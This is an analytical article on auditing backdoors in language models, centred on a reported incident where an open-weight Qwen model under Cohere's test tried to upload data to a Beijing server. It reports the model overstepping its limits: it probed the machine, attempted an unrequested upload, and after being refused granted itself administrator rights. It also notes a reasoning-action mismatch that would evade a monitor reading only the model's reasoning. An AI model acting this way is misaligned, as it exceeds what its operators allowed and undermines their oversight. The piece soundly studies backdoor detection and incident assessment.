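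Losing an ownership mark might easily do less than a sixth of the harm a backdoor would. Losing a safety trigger might do at least that much, since either one could leave the public with a model that helps with dangerous requests. The auditor should therefore find out what kind of trigger it is before removing it, and the quickest way is often to ask the developer.

Removal can also fail without anyone noticing. In the Sleeper Agents study, adversarial training stopped the bad responses to the prompts used in training but not to the real trigger. An auditor who has recovered only an approximate trigger could get the same result. After any repair, someone has to retest the exact suspicious string and every declared safeguard.

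Reversible measures are better while the verdict is open. The provider of a hosted model can block a string, return to an earlier version or remove an agent's network access, and can undo each step within hours if the trigger proves legitimate. For downloaded copies, the developer can only warn users.

### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere caught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from China's Alibaba that anyone can download and run, trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that this happened inside a closed test environment, just after the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

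Constantin (2026) describes the test in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read the machine's network settings. It then tried to send a short test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba's cloud service. The test environment had no outside connection, so the upload failed.

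Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that the upload contained only the fixed string and none of what the model had just learned about the machine. Even a successful upload would have revealed little beyond the machine's network address.

The behavior was rare in Cohere's tests, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Cohere estimated that a service handling ten million actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. That estimate assumes the true rate is no higher than the rate in the tests. If the test rate is based on a single event in about 100,000 actions, the true rate could be nearly five times as high.

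When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. One normal run can't show how often this prompt leads to an upload, but it is evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt. A backdoor as reliable as the one Microsoft's researchers edited into Nemotron would produce a normal re-run about 1% of the time at most, though that would rise to 50% for a backdoor that worked half the time. The trigger could also have been in something that changed between runs, such as the reasoning the model had written before the upload.

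### A leftover from training

Most of the researchers quoted in the coverage think the model picked up the behavior by accident. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* how this could happen. Developers train agents on practice tasks in simulated computer systems. If Alibaba's simulations often involved saving files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do this and might occasionally repeat it where it doesn't belong.

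Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report in which researchers quickly dismissed the idea of espionage. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training simulators. One initial skeptic reviewed the records Cohere released and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

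Other critics thought the model was doing its job. The task involved curl, a program for transferring files, and a security analyst might run a harmless transfer to see what it leaves in the logs. But Franzen points out that the task asked for a rule, not an upload, and that the rule was supposed to detect a file being downloaded and then run, which is different from uploading one.

The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its action is probably less serious than it looks. A model that says it will use no tools and then uses one could be concealing its plan. But Cornelißen, citing The Register, adds that the same reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. This suggests the reasoning was confused and makes deliberate concealment less likely. Either way, someone who monitored the agent only by reading its reasoning would have missed the upload.

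In another test, the model tried to create a temporary disk in memory without the necessary rights. Constantin reports that when the system refused, the model used a Linux feature to give itself administrator rights in a private part of the system. This fits a general tendency to overstep instructions better than it fits a backdoor meant to send files to Beijing.

### What the replays measured

To find out what had set off the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own recorded command and had it complete the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, which Cohere interprets as an attempt to obtain credentials. When Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a server on Cohere's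 watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

The second increase is less striking than it looks. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so adding the option would make almost any model write one. If all the watchlist servers count as web addresses, their share of addresses rose from about one in eight to one in four after the change, so most of the 46-fold increase comes from the model writing more addresses of every kind.

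In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point reports repeating the exercise from a later starting point. It cut the recorded upload command off just before the destination and let the model finish it 64 times. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine, according to Wes (2026) in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*.

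The 64 replays produced 52 different destinations, so no single destination can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of replays. A backdoor built to collect stolen files would presumably name the collector's server nearly every time, so this is evidence against a fixed destination. The replays included the original prompt's context up to the cut, so a trigger in that text should still have been active. They don't rule out a backdoor that makes a model start uploads without specifying a destination, although it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from one.

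Neither company's replays can show how often the model starts an upload. The probability that it sends something to a particular server *h* during a task is a product of three others:

$$
\Pr(\text{upload to } h \mid \text{task}) = \Pr(\text{tool call} \mid \text{task}) \times \Pr(\text{upload} \mid \text{tool call}) \times \Pr(h \mid \text{upload})
$$

Check Point's 64 replays estimate only the last factor, because each began with the upload command already written. Cohere's replays also began inside a command. Each set's results would be the same whether the model made an unrequested tool call in one task out of ten or one out of a million. Wes reports that Check Point acknowledges this limit.

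Check Point also tried an earlier starting point and swapped the order of curl and wget, another download program, in the command that checks which programs are installed. This changed how often the model then used curl to contact the network. Because such a trivial edit had an effect, the model seems to have been continuing a familiar pattern of text, and Cohere's percentages depend heavily on the exact words the researchers supplied.

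A comparison with other models would have been more informative. Franzen notes that Cohere published no equivalent results for Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi, OpenAI's open models or its own models. If a US model completed the same commands with Amazon addresses about as often as Qwen used Alibaba's, Qwen's choice of Alibaba would be unremarkable. Before Check Point published its replays, Cornelißen reported that a set of 64 addresses Qwen generated also included Amazon and Microsoft servers.

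### Interests and missing replies

Both companies have a commercial interest in how the incident is interpreted. Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments, and Reuters notes that it competes with Qwen. In its post, Cohere promotes those models and asks governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst also said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which is a broader claim than one incident with one model can support.

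Check Point sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers worry about agents in general. That gives it less reason than Cohere to blame Alibaba and some reason to prefer "confused agent" to "backdoor". These interests don't make either company's data wrong. Cohere released a record of the incident and a script for reproducing the completions, which let outsiders criticize its interpretation. But it released only one record, which according to Cornelißen ends before the result of the upload command.

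Alibaba could answer some of the open questions, but it doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Reuters couldn't reach the company outside business hours on the day of the announcement, and Alibaba hadn't answered VentureBeat or The Register by the next day. Coverage from mid-November still mentions no explanation.

When VentureBeat sent a request to the same storage bucket address, the server replied that the bucket did not exist. As Franzen points out, it might have existed during Cohere's test, and nobody has established who controlled it if it did. If the name is free, an attacker who had no part in training the model could presumably register it and collect whatever other copies of the model upload there, even if the uploads were accidental.

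### The verdict on Qwen

On this evidence, the upload attempt should be classed as "unresolved", with an accident the more likely explanation. Nobody has identified an input that reliably sets the behavior off, so it isn't clear that there is a trigger. The model may do this at random on rare occasions. There is no evidence that anyone planted the behavior, and the normal re-run and scattered destinations both make the simplest kind of backdoor less likely.

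The verdict can't be "accidental" yet, because the training explanation is plausible but no records support it. Owen (2026) reports in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* that security researchers at Zenity Labs consider the behavior a benign leftover from training, while Cohere maintains that the evidence is inconclusive. Cohere's position better reflects what anyone has shown, though Zenity's guess is probably right.

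Companies that use the model can act before the investigation ends. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from it until then, and argues that restricting a model's permissions requires less evidence than accusing its maker. Owen passes on Cohere's advice to block an agent's outgoing connections by default and allow only the destinations a task needs. Logging blocked attempts also matters, because a behavior this rare is unlikely to show up in a short test.

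These measures have little downside here. An agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files, and nobody has suggested that the upload protects anyone, so blocking it doesn't disable a safeguard. Removing the behavior from the weights would be much harder to justify, because nobody knows what to train against or how to tell whether the training had worked.

Further tests could change the verdict. Researchers could run the original task from the beginning many times, without supplying any part of a command. If the rate for this task is one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one more upload, which may be too expensive for outsiders. It would be cheaper to give the same partial commands to models from other companies.

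Alibaba holds the most useful evidence. If its training simulations regularly saved test strings to similar buckets, the verdict would become "accidental", and Alibaba could remove those examples before training its next model. If its records contained examples that paired some cue with an upload, and nobody had approved them or told users about them, the behavior would be a backdoor. Alibaba's cloud division could also check whether the bucket existed on the day of the test and, if so, which customer had created it.
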